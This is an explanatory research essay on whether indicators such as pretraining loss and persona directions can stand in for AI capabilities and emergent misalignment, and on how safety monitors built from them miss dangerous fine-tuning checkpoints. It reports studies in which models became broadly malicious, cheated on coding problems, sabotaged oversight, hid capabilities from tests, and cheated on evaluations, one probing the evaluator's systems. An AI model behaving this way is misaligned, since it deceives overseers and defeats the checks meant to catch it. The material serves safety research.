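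In these cases, a developer relying on loss would expect too much of the longer run. Expecting too little is worse for safety, and Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found an example of this in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. They varied only the weight decay during pretraining, then fine-tuned the resulting models on reasoning tasks. For a model with a billion weights and 140 training tokens per weight, a weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest loss, but 0.3 gave the best reasoning after fine-tuning. A developer who compared only losses would have ranked the model that went on to reason better as the weaker one. In four of the five groups of models they trained, the best weight decay for later reasoning was higher than the best for loss.

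### Curves that break

Even without fine-tuning, the path from loss to test score is often irregular. Many forecasts assume that the score follows a curve such as

score = a × e^(c × loss) + b,

which a developer can fit to small models and extend to large ones. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported good forecasts. Only 18 of them, or 39 percent, followed a smooth and predictable curve. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to be of use. The earlier study had forecast averages over many tasks, which can be regular even if most of the tasks are not. A dangerous capability is more like a single task than an average.

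Measuring loss on different text can also reverse a conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of questions about conversations. The RedPajama models seemed to reach good scores sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to do so when it was measured on computer code.

An indicator sometimes seems to fail mainly because the experiment included too little variation. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no relation between loss and score, but their losses covered only a narrow range. Another group's models covered a wider range and showed a trend. Cancer researchers had the same difficulty when all the treatments in their trials worked about equally well.

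### Choosing between 25 datasets

*DataDecide*, the closest thing to a large set of clinical trials, trained 1,050 models, with three seeds for each combination of 25 datasets and 14 model sizes. The outcome to be predicted (T) is the average accuracy of models with a billion weights on ten multiple-choice tests. The stand-in (S) is the score of a smaller model trained on the same dataset.

The study's main measure is decision accuracy. For every pair of datasets A and B, it asks whether the small models pick the same winner as the large ones:

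decision accuracy = (pairs with the same winner) / (all pairs).

Suppose there are only four datasets.

| Dataset | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 34% | 52% |
| B | 36% | 50% |
| C | 31% | 47% |
| D | 30% | 41% |

The small models get five of the six pairs right and A against B wrong, so decision accuracy is 5/6, or 83 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If a lucky seed had lifted the small model for D to 40 percent, all three of D's pairs would also have been wrong, and decision accuracy would have fallen to 33 percent. Because one bad reading can affect many pairs, the 300 pairs in the real study are much weaker evidence than 300 independent comparisons would be.

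Models with 150 million weights ranked about 80 percent of the dataset pairs correctly, a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of about 0.6, using roughly 2 percent of the compute of the large models. Unlike R² across trials, decision accuracy (the share of pairs ranked correctly) ignores the size of the differences, so a mistake about two nearly equal datasets counts as much as a mistake about the best and the worst. Some mistakes are unavoidable because even the large models' scores for one dataset could vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

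The researchers also used several model sizes at once to extrapolate each dataset's loss to the larger scale, then converted the predicted loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. None of the eight variants they tested made better decisions for the same compute than ranking models of one size. In principle, extrapolation should have an advantage because, unlike a ranking at one size, it can predict that one dataset will overtake another as models grow.

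The surrogate in this study is a separate, smaller run, whereas blood pressure and the previous-token head are measured earlier in the same patient or run. Using the smaller run is more like testing a drug on mice before giving it to people. A lucky seed in the small model doesn't predict a lucky seed in the large one, so individual-level surrogacy has no meaning here and only the trial-level question remains. A good result also doesn't show that there would have been a warning sign in an early checkpoint of the large run.

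*DataDecide* also offers some evidence on the metric dispute. On two programming tests, small models did so poorly that their accuracy was almost useless for choosing between datasets. Using the probability they gave to a correct solution instead raised decision accuracy to about 80 percent. The same change didn't help on two maths tests. There, the small models' probabilities predicted those of the large models well but didn't predict the large models' accuracy, so a smooth metric can be easy to forecast and still be a poor surrogate for ability.

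### Reading along with a worked solution

The probability of a correct answer is a form of loss, measured on text that matters for the task. Patel and colleagues extend this measurement to full worked solutions. They give a model a problem with its solution and record the model's next-token prediction at each point in the solution. The model always sees the correct steps so far, so it can show partial understanding of a problem it could not solve alone.

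Each of their statistics combines a measure m of how well the model did at token t with a weight w for how much that token should count:

Φ = Σ w_t m_t / Σ w_t.

One useful version sets m to 1 if the model's top prediction matches the solution and 0 otherwise, and gives rare tokens more weight. Here is an invented example with a solution four tokens long.

| Token | Weight | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
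| so | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| the | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| determinant | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| vanishes | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

Both models predict three of the four tokens correctly, but Model 2 scores higher because it got the mathematical term right and missed only "the". Model 1 scores (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.8)/2.0 = 0.55, and Model 2 scores (0.2 + 0.9 + 0.8)/2.0 = 0.95.

Ten measures and eight ways of weighting give 80 such statistics. Patel and colleagues calculated them for 18 models, using solutions written by three strong AI models, and used them to try to rank the 18 models by their scores on hard reasoning tests. They chose or fitted each method on four tests and evaluated it on two others.

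| Method | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| Best single statistic | 0.54 |
| Three statistics combined | 0.78 |
| All 80 combined | 0.81 |

An existing method that measures a weighted loss on worked solutions reached only 0.33, so measuring loss on more relevant text was not enough. The 0.81 is probably a little higher than it would be for completely new models, because the 18 models evaluated included the ones used for fitting. The comparison also puts loss at a disadvantage, because the models were trained on different data.

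On the *DataDecide* models, a single statistic ranked more than 85 percent of pairs correctly using about a hundred-thousandth of the large models' compute. Ranking small models by their test scores took about 10,000 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy. Because the statistic was the best of 80 and there were only 25 datasets, some of its accuracy may be due to luck.

Patel and colleagues also made forecasts within one run, the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. They fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps and predicted accuracy on ten tests at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points with their statistics, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with the number of steps alone, so loss was no better a predictor than the step count. The results varied a lot between tests, with their method most accurate on five, loss on three and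 the step count on two. On one test of science questions, their forecast was off by nearly 7 points, while the forecast from the step count was almost exact. A single run cannot show whether the method would also detect that a particular seed was ahead of schedule.

For a dangerous capability, this approach requires worked solutions but does not require the model to succeed, which is an advantage early in training. Getting the best results also required fitting the combination on a set of models with known scores.

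### Which changes to a recipe loss can judge

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, come closest to directly testing the Prentice criterion for loss. They plotted loss on general text against loss on the correct answers to test questions for more than 6,000 checkpoints. Checkpoints from one training recipe form a curve. The researchers changed one part of the recipe, trained again and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the same curve. If they did, the change affected the test result only as much as its effect on general loss would predict.

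Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate documents moved it slightly. Changing the tokenizer had a minor effect when loss was measured per byte of text instead of per token. Switching from a transformer to Mamba, a very different architecture, made little difference. Changing model size, context length or optimiser settings, including weight decay, also made little difference.

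Han and colleagues found that weight decay mattered, which seems to contradict that last result, but they fine-tuned their models before testing them, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not. Loss can apparently account for weight decay's effect on a model's present abilities, but not for its effect on what the model can easily learn.

Lourie and colleagues rely on the same regularity in their 2026 paper, and recommend loss for comparing architectures and optimiser settings as long as the data stays fixed. When they compared two positions for a transformer's normalisation layers, test scores for both followed the same curve against loss. But in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a wide model with 64 layers had a clearly lower training loss than a narrow one with 256 layers after the same 250 billion tokens, yet did slightly worse on tests. Small differences in loss may also mean nothing.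 In *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026), models trained with two different optimisers differed in loss by 0.017 and had average test scores of 41.7 and 42.0 percent.

Pretraining loss can stand in for downstream capability when model size or training length changes, and usually when the architecture or optimiser changes. This assumes that the data is the same, the difference in loss is not tiny, and the capability is broad and shows up when someone prompts the model. Loss is a poor surrogate when the data changes, and even with the same data it is unreliable for predicting what a model could do after fine-tuning. Once fine-tuning begins, loss on held-out examples is somewhat informative. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports weak to strong rank correlations with judged quality (−0.38 to −0.88) among runs with the same model and dataset.

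A narrow capability could go undetected even under the best conditions, because loss is an average over all the text. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. The overall loss would fall by 0.0004, about a fortieth of the difference between the two optimisers.

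## Persona directions as a stand-in for emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, sometimes praising dictators or recommending crimes. When the training data instead presented the same code as material for a security course, most of this misbehaviour disappeared.

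Insecure code is one of many causes of emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and every dataset produced broad misalignment. One model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers had a similar effect.

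One explanation for emergent misalignment is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its pretraining text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious characters because they make bad advice more likely, and the model then takes on the rest of their behaviour too. If this is right, a measure of how active such a character is inside the model (S) might stand in for the model's disposition to misbehave (T).

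### Measuring the misalignment

Most studies use the scoring method of Betley and colleagues. A second AI model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and separately for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a cutoff meant to exclude gibberish.

The measured misalignment rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues found 20 percent of answers misaligned on eight selected questions but only 6 percent on 48 questions they had registered in advance. Studies also disagree about whether to count incoherent answers in the denominator. A model with a 5 percent rate in one study could therefore be more misaligned than a model with a 10 percent rate in another.

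### Finding a persona direction

The activations at one layer of a model are a list of several thousand numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. A persona direction is a direction in that space associated with a type of character. The simplest way to find one is to run the model with instructions to be malicious, run it again with instructions to be decent, and take the difference between the average activations:

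d = (h₊ − h₋) / ‖h₊ − h₋‖.

The direction d is the difference between the model's average activations under malicious and decent instructions, scaled to length 1. To score a checkpoint, researchers average its activations over neutral prompts to get h, then calculate h · d. Suppose activations have only two dimensions, and the averages are (5, 4) for malicious instructions and (2, 0) for decent ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so d is (0.6, 0.8). If fine-tuning moves h from (1, 2) to (2, 3), the score rises from 2.2 to 3.6.

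Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set,

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where b is constant and almost all the z values are zero for any one input. Each direction is a feature, and its z value is how active it is. Features often correspond to something a person can recognise.

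Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features. They selected 1,000 whose activity on the test questions had risen after fine-tuning on bad data, then added each one to the activations of the original GPT-4o, a technique called steering, to see whether it made the model misbehave. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the toxic persona feature. Subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The feature is therefore a cause of misalignment, but it can still mislead as an indicator if a new training method produces misalignment in a different way.

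### An alarm at 5 percent bad data

A single cut-off on the rise in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. This is closer to trial-level evidence than a correlation among seeds would be, because the models had different training data. But the test was fairly easy, both because the researchers picked the feature out of millions partly because it rose in many of these same misaligned models, and because the aligned models all had a misalignment score of zero, which left few borderline cases.

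Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples, mixing good and bad data in different proportions. Misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature had already risen substantially at 5 percent bad data, when the misalignment score was still 0.

They describe this as detecting undesirable behaviour earlier, but each mixture was a separate training run. The feature responded to a smaller share of bad data, not sooner within a run. The models with 5 percent bad data finished training with a score of 0, so there was no lead time to measure, and by the usual definition an alarm on those runs would have been a false alarm.

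That verdict is justified only if the test would have found any misalignment that was there. The true rate might be low but not zero. Finding no misaligned answers out of 44 is compatible with a rate as high as 6.6 percent, and lowering that limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 answers with none misaligned. The model might also misbehave only in certain contexts. Or the feature might reflect only that the model has learned to give bad health advice occasionally, with no wider change in disposition.

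Several experiments could tell these apart. Researchers could ask the model many more questions, including some that resemble the training data. They could also continue fine-tuning the 5 percent model on bad data and see whether it becomes misaligned after fewer examples than a model trained only on good data. If it does, the feature reflected a real change. Researchers also need a harmless dataset that raises the feature, perhaps dialogue for villains in clearly labelled fiction. If training on it raised the feature just as much and no test found misbehaviour, a rise of that size would be poor evidence of danger.

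In one case, a score of 0 percent on the main misalignment test was clearly too reassuring. Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on coding problems. It got that score, but the toxic persona feature was more active than before, and other tests found more deception and sabotage of oversight. An alarm based on this feature would have correctly flagged the model, although the feature had been chosen to detect a different kind of misbehaviour.

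To choose the feature, the researchers needed questions that already brought out the misalignment. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100. A person reading those 100 might have noticed it, but would also have had to decide which of the others mattered.

### A monitor with seven directions

*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, by Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), tests persona-like directions as an alarm during training. The researchers fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights using low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The monitor uses seven directions, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. The researchers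 computed each direction as a difference of means in the original model.

Every 10 steps, the monitor runs 115 neutral prompts through the model and calculates how far its activations have moved along each of the seven directions since fine-tuning began. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, uses these seven numbers to predict the misalignment rate. The alarm goes off if the predicted rate is above 6 percent.

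Nghiem and colleagues fitted the monitor on four datasets and tested it on three others, which gave 468 checkpoints from 36 runs. Of these, 217 were dangerous, meaning their measured misalignment rate was above 6 percent. The table compares their monitor with alternatives.

| What the monitor measures | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
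| One "evil" persona direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Main axis of movement among the seven traits | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Size of the overall change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Training loss was a poor indicator because a model can learn harmful and harmless data equally well. The choice of directions also mattered. Seven directions for unrelated qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9 percent of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9 percent. A sparse autoencoder missed at least 31.8 percent, but it had only 256 features, so this result is weak evidence about OpenAI's much larger one.

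The error rates are uncertain, even with 468 checkpoints. Each checkpoint's misalignment rate comes from at most 72 answers, so one answer can decide whether it counts as dangerous, since four misaligned answers out of 72 is 5.6 percent and five is 6.9 percent. All 24 runs that became dangerous used one of two datasets of risky or misleading professional advice, and the monitor had already been exposed to bad medical advice. The other 12 runs used sequences of numbers, which barely moved the activations. None of them set off the alarm, but that is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 22 percent, even for runs this easy.

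### Detection without much warning

The monitor usually detects misalignment only when it appears. In the 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came before the measured rate crossed 6 percent in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The average lead time was 0.4 steps. The loss had much the same limitation in Howe's copying experiments. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor mainly for deciding when to run a full behavioural test, since it avoids the expense of generating answers and paying a judge to read them. All five of its false positives came from runs that later became dangerous, so those alarms were early by at least one checkpoint.

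Nadaf tried to forecast much earlier, from the first step of fine-tuning. For each of 75 groups of questions, he calculated how much that step would raise the probability of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one. The results correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes he measured up to 375 steps later. This correlation is across questions within a recipe, so it shows which questions fine-tuning will affect most, not whether a dataset will cause misalignment. Insecure code scored slightly higher than the same code with an educational framing, but ordinary chat scored higher than either. Any threshold that flagged insecure code would therefore also have flagged ordinary chat.

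### Harmless training also moves the activations

Nghiem and colleagues made a better set of negatives from a dataset about extreme sports. They took 1,000 prompts with answers that endorsed recklessness and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. They trained the same models on either the reckless or the safe answers, so the runs differed only in the answers.

In two of the four models, safe training moved the activations 72 and 65 percent as far as reckless training did, so an alarm based only on distance could easily have failed to distinguish them. The misalignment rate was at most 0.5 percent after safe training in any model, compared with 7 to 26 percent after reckless training. The seven-direction monitor flagged 0.9 percent of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2 percent of dangerous ones, because safe and reckless training produced different patterns across the seven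 directions. It did worst on Qwen, where it missed four of eight dangerous checkpoints.

Longer training also causes false alarms. In harmless runs of 626 steps, an alarm based on the main axis of movement flagged about 69 percent of checkpoints. Accounting for the number of steps removed nearly all of these false alarms, but this also required adding a long harmless run to the fitting data.

### What happens when the recipe changes

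The monitor relies on the relation between movement along a persona direction and misalignment in earlier training runs. That relation can change with the training recipe, much as a surrogate endpoint in cancer trials may work for one class of drug and not another.

| Change | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8% |
| Full fine-tuning instead of low-rank | 21.7% |
| A new 14-billion-weight model, Phi-4 | 0% |
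| A new 14-billion-weight model, Qwen | 100% |
| A starting model that is already misaligned | 100% |

Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. The monitor still ranked the fully fine-tuned checkpoints well, but it predicted too little misalignment, so it missed dangerous checkpoints that a threshold of about 3.5 percent would have caught. The same movement along the seven directions came with more misalignment under full fine-tuning than under low-rank fine-tuning. The Prentice criterion fails because misalignment (T) still depends on the training method once movement along the directions (S) is known.

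Nghiem and colleagues applied a monitor fitted on the four smaller models to the new ones. After they refitted it on Qwen's own runs, its miss rate was 16.4 percent. Refitting did not fix the monitor for models that started out misaligned. It flagged every checkpoint at thresholds up to 15 percent, and higher thresholds reduced false alarms but missed more misaligned checkpoints. This is probably because the monitor measures change since the start of the run, and these models had changed before the run began.

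The monitor's most serious weakness appeared when it was tested on bad medical advice that had been left out of its fitting data. It missed every dangerous checkpoint for Qwen and Gemma, and 85 percent of them for LLaMA. A random forest averages outcomes from its fitting data, so it can't predict a rate higher than any in that data. Without the medical data, no Qwen or Gemma run had gone above 6 percent, so their monitors could never raise an alarm, however far the activations moved.

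The examples can come from a different subject. When the fitting data included reckless sports but no professional advice, the monitor missed only 7.6 percent of dangerous checkpoints on the advice datasets. But the monitor can recognise misalignment only after somebody has produced it in the same or a similar model.

### Low-rank and full fine-tuning compared

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared low-rank and full fine-tuning by training Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, on the same insecure code with each method. Across four pooled seeds of the chat version, 3.4 percent of answers were misaligned after low-rank fine-tuning and 0.3 percent after full fine-tuning.

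They also derived a persona direction from the difference between activations on misaligned and aligned answers, and measured its cosine with the change that training made to the activations. The cosine is 1 if the change points exactly along the persona direction and −1 if it points the opposite way. In low-rank fine-tuning, the rank limits how complex the change to the weights can be. The table gives results from one run of each kind, with the cosine measured both on the answers that defined the direction and on the original model's answers to unrelated questions.

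| Training | Misaligned answers | Cosine, defining answers | Cosine, independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 | −0.03 |
| Rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| Full | 0.1% | −0.10 | −0.21 |

On the defining answers, low-rank and full fine-tuning moved the model in opposite directions. On the independent answers, all four runs moved the model away from the persona, including one in which a tenth of answers were misaligned. An alarm for any movement towards the persona would have worked on the defining answers but missed every misaligned model on the independent ones.

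The runs fell in the same order on both measures, so the direction still ranked these recipes correctly. Full fine-tuning moved the model away from the persona by about as much on secure code as on insecure code, so that movement comes from the method, not the harmful data. A developer should therefore compare each run with a control run that uses the same method and harmless data.

For one of the five seeds, the indicator would probably have given a false alarm. Low-rank fine-tuning with that seed produced no more misalignment than secure code did, but the activations moved 6.6 units along the persona direction, compared with an average of 7.9 across all five seeds.

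There may not be a single persona direction to monitor. Drake and Eberstadt extracted directions from models trained on code and on medical, financial and sports advice. After correcting for activations varying much more in some directions than others, they found a cosine of 0.27 between the code and medical directions and between 0.03 and 0.12 for the other pairs. Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations cut its misalignment from 21 to 10 percent, but removing the code direction did not reduce it. These results are less encouraging than OpenAI's, where one feature worked for every dataset, though the two studies used different models and different ways of finding the direction.

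### Pushing against the direction

Suppressing a persona direction during training increased misalignment in an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, although one would expect suppression to help if the direction causes misalignment. Throughout full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, they subtracted a fixed multiple of the direction from the activations, and they stopped before testing the model. With three seeds at each size, misalignment rose from 19 to 28 percent in the 32-billion-weight model and from 24 to 50 percent in a 7-billion-weight one. Subtracting a random direction of the same length did not raise it.

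Nadaf got the opposite result with a related intervention on Qwen2.5-14B. He had the original model process the same answers under instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, then extracted a small set of persona directions from the differences in activations. During fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, he removed the part of the activations that lay in the subspace spanned by these directions. Misalignment fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5 percent.

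The table lists the main differences. It includes another experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, in which they too removed the persona component and misalignment fell.

| | Drake and Eberstadt, subtraction | Drake and Eberstadt, removal | Nadaf, removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5, 7B and 32B | Qwen2.5, 32B | Qwen2.5, 14B |
| Method | Full fine-tuning | Low-rank | Low-rank |
| Data | Bad medical advice | Insecure code | Narrow harmful data |
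| Source of direction | Answers of a misaligned model | Answers of misaligned models | Original model |
| Intervention | Subtract a fixed amount | Set the component to zero | Set the components to zero |
| Misaligned answers | 19% to 28% (32B), 24% to 50% (7B) | 5.1% to 1.2% | 27.7% to 0.0% |

The type of intervention could explain the difference by itself. Suppose the model fits the bad data best when its component along the persona direction is x. If a program subtracts c at every step, the model has to learn a component of x + c to end up at x. When the subtraction stops, the extra c remains, and the model is more misaligned than it would have been. If the program instead sets the component to zero, nothing the model learns along that direction affects the loss, so training creates no pressure to increase it. Nadaf explains the difference in much the same way.

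Drake and Eberstadt put more weight on the data. Insecure code doesn't require a malicious character, so taking on the character is only a shortcut. A model that can't use the shortcut learns to write insecure code in some other way. Bad medical advice is openly harmful, so they suggest the character is part of what the model has to learn. Their two experiments can't settle the question because the method, the data and the intervention all differed between them. It would help to set the component to zero during full fine-tuning on medical advice, or to subtract a fixed amount during low-rank fine-tuning on code.

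In Nadaf's experiment, the successful intervention also stopped the model from showing the narrow behaviour in the training data, and the model's score for that behaviour fell from 0.90 to zero. The intervention may have stopped the model from learning bad behaviour of any kind. But when Drake and Eberstadt removed the component during training on insecure code, the model still learned most of the narrow skill.

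In the surrogate paradox, an intervention improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome. The subtraction result resembles this, but whether it is an example depends on when the developer measures the surrogate. During the subtraction, the activations are further from the persona than they would otherwise be, and the model looks safer. After the subtraction stops, a new measurement might well show that the model has moved towards the persona. A developer who intervenes on an indicator during training should therefore measure it again with the intervention switched off.

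Even that may not be enough after someone edits the finished model. Nadaf changed a misaligned model's weights so that they no longer wrote directly to the persona subspace. Adding a small amount of the persona to the model's activations then brought back the misaligned answers, and the dose required was the same as before the edit. When he extracted the persona directions again, about 97 percent of their structure lay inside that same subspace.

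### One rate, several kinds of misbehaviour

These studies all judge the indicator mainly against an overall misalignment rate, but models with the same rate can misbehave in different ways. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and help with dangerous weapons. They used 3,202 test items, excluded any on the same subject as the training data, and compared each model with its state before fine-tuning. Models with nearly the same rate on the usual eight questions could have very different profiles across the eight behaviours.

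An indicator could track the overall rate of misaligned behaviour well and still miss the behaviour that matters most. Wang and colleagues found that adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while adding a feature associated with sarcasm did reduce its accuracy. If illegal advice and deception usually rise together, a direction that tracks only illegal advice will look like a good surrogate for both until training on a new dataset increases deception alone.

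Nghiem and colleagues checked their monitor against a second test, with 140 prompts covering the seven traits separately. The monitor missed 4 percent of the checkpoints that this test classed as unsafe, but 21 percent for Qwen. They combined the seven traits into one score, so the check doesn't show which kinds of misbehaviour the monitor missed.

Domingues and colleagues also measured general ability, because a model that has become less competent can give harmful answers without any change in disposition. But their profiles come from one seed per model and dataset. When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, one seed in five produced almost no misalignment, so some differences between the profiles may be due to the seed rather than the data.

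## Validating an indicator when the capability does not show in behaviour

Researchers studying persona directions judged their indicators against a misalignment score, but one model whose toxic persona feature had risen scored 0 percent even though other tests showed it to be deceptive. Any validation has this problem when T is a hidden capability, because researchers must measure T to find out whether S predicts it, and ordinary tests miss a hidden capability by definition. Researchers running a cancer trial may have to wait ten years for the true endpoint, but they can then count deaths almost without error, whereas a developer who waits that long still has only a test score that may be wrong.

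*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well on representative inputs. It possesses the capability if it does so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional would, but it could not include a French dictionary. It is hard to show that a model lacks a capability in this sense, because someone may later find a better prompt. A pass is therefore usually stronger evidence than a fail, which is a problem for safety tests, where a fail is the reassuring result.

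### An internal signal while accuracy is at chance

Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, reports a case where an internal measurement and a behavioural test disagreed. He trained small recurrent-depth transformers, with 30 million weights, to answer questions about an invented world of entities and relations. A recurrent-depth transformer passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly before it answers, four layers in this case, which lets it reason for several steps without writing anything down. A two-hop question requires following two relations in turn, as in "Who taught Anna's brother?", and a three-hop question requires three. There were forty possible answers, so a random guess would be right 2.5 percent of the time. Training moved on to longer questions each time accuracy on unseen questions exceeded 95 percent.

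At one checkpoint, accuracy on new two-hop questions was 2.5 percent, no better than guessing. But a measure of how the network's internal state responded to a question's content was 93.25. That was higher than both the 88.5 from a control for how the network parses a question and the 89.5 that Lam-Muir had set in advance as the boundary for confounding. The networks did later learn to answer two-hop questions.

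Lam-Muir infers only that the internal measure had exceeded its bounds while behaviour was still at floor. He does not infer that the network could already answer two-hop questions, or that it acquired the mechanism then. That caution seems right, because the margin over the boundary was 3.75 points and one reading can't even show that S and T move together during a run.

He also trained probes to predict the right answer from a network's activations on questions it had not yet answered correctly. He did this for one network trained on English-like sentences and another trained on symbols.

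| Correct answers on held-out questions | Sentences | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the trained network | 5.6% | 10.2% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| Using only how common each answer is | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Guessing | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The symbolic result is fairly convincing. The result for sentences is less than one percentage point better than what could be achieved just by knowing which answers are common. In both cases, all the correct predictions came from about half of the forty answers or fewer.

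The network trained on sentences took 13,055 epochs to master three-hop questions, and during that time it never got more than 3 of 40 four-hop questions right. It then mastered four-hop questions in 8 epochs. The network may already have had the ability without expressing it, or the long three-hop stage may have built parts that made the next skill quick to learn. Lam-Muir leaves both possibilities open because the test scores would be the same either way.

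### A curve that moves because its questions change

Lam-Muir planned to run the probe at successive checkpoints to see whether the signal grew, but concluded that the curve was non-identifiable, meaning that the data could not determine it, however carefully he measured. This was because the probe used only questions that the network could not yet answer, so each question left the set once the network learned it.

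Suppose there are 100 questions the network cannot yet answer, 50 easy and 50 hard. The probe is right on 12 percent of the easy ones and 4 percent of the hard ones, an average of 8 percent. Later the network learns to answer all the easy questions, so only the hard ones remain in the set, and the probe's accuracy on those rises to 6 percent. The average therefore falls from 8 to 6 percent, even though the probe became more accurate on the questions that remain.

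In Lam-Muir's data, only 55 percent of the eligible questions remained eligible from one checkpoint to the next, and about 9 percent left at each step because the network had learned them. He looked for a fixed set of questions that covered all forty answers at least twice and stayed eligible for just two successive checkpoints, but found none in any of the 136 possible windows. He had decided in advance not to smooth the curve or relax the requirements, because doing so would have produced a number without answering his research question.

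A developer could make the same mistake by tracking an indicator only on tasks that a model still fails, because that set of tasks changes during training. Keeping every task in the set would fix this, but the curve would then mix abilities the model already shows with abilities it doesn't, and the developer would need another way to separate them.

### How an imperfect test changes the verdict

Even with a fixed set of models, errors in the test can reverse the ranking of two indicators. Suppose a developer has 1,000 models, of which 200 have a dangerous capability. The test detects the capability in 100 of the 200, misses it in the other 100, and gives no false positives.

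| | Indicator A | Indicator B |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms, 100 models with the capability visible | 90 | 95 |
| Alarms, 100 models with the capability hidden | 90 | 5 |
| Alarms, 800 models without the capability | 40 | 8 |
| Miss rate according to the test | 10% | 5% |
| False-alarm rate according to the test | 14.4% | 1.4% |
| True miss rate | 10% | 50% |
| True false-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |

Indicator A is good, but scoring it against the test turns its 90 correct alarms on hidden capabilities into false alarms, so its false-alarm rate looks nearly three times as high as it is. Indicator B misses half of the dangerous models but looks excellent, because the test misses almost the same ones. A developer who trusted the test would therefore choose B.

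An indicator fitted to the test's results could easily end up like B, because those results would label the hidden cases as safe. So could an indicator that relies on the same outward signs as the test. By contrast, an internal measure gets no credit for detecting something the test misses.

A developer who knows that the test detects half of all cases can correct for the cases it misses. The test confirmed 100 cases, so there should be about 200. Indicator A gave an alarm in 90 percent of the confirmed cases, which suggests 180 alarms among the 200. It gave 220 alarms in all, which leaves 40 false alarms among the other 800 models. That is a rate of 5 percent, which is correct. This calculation assumes that the indicator works equally well on visible and hidden cases. For B, it gives 190 correct alarms out of a total of 108. This is impossible, so the assumption must be wrong for B. If the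 errors overlapped less, the calculation could give a plausible but wrong answer.

A model can also pass a test without having the ability being tested, for example by cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a monitor to detect cheating in its evaluations and treats the number of detected cases as a lower bound. A configuration error had made one cybersecurity test impossible to solve, so any pass would have been false. During that test, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that cheating also heavily compromised an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluator.

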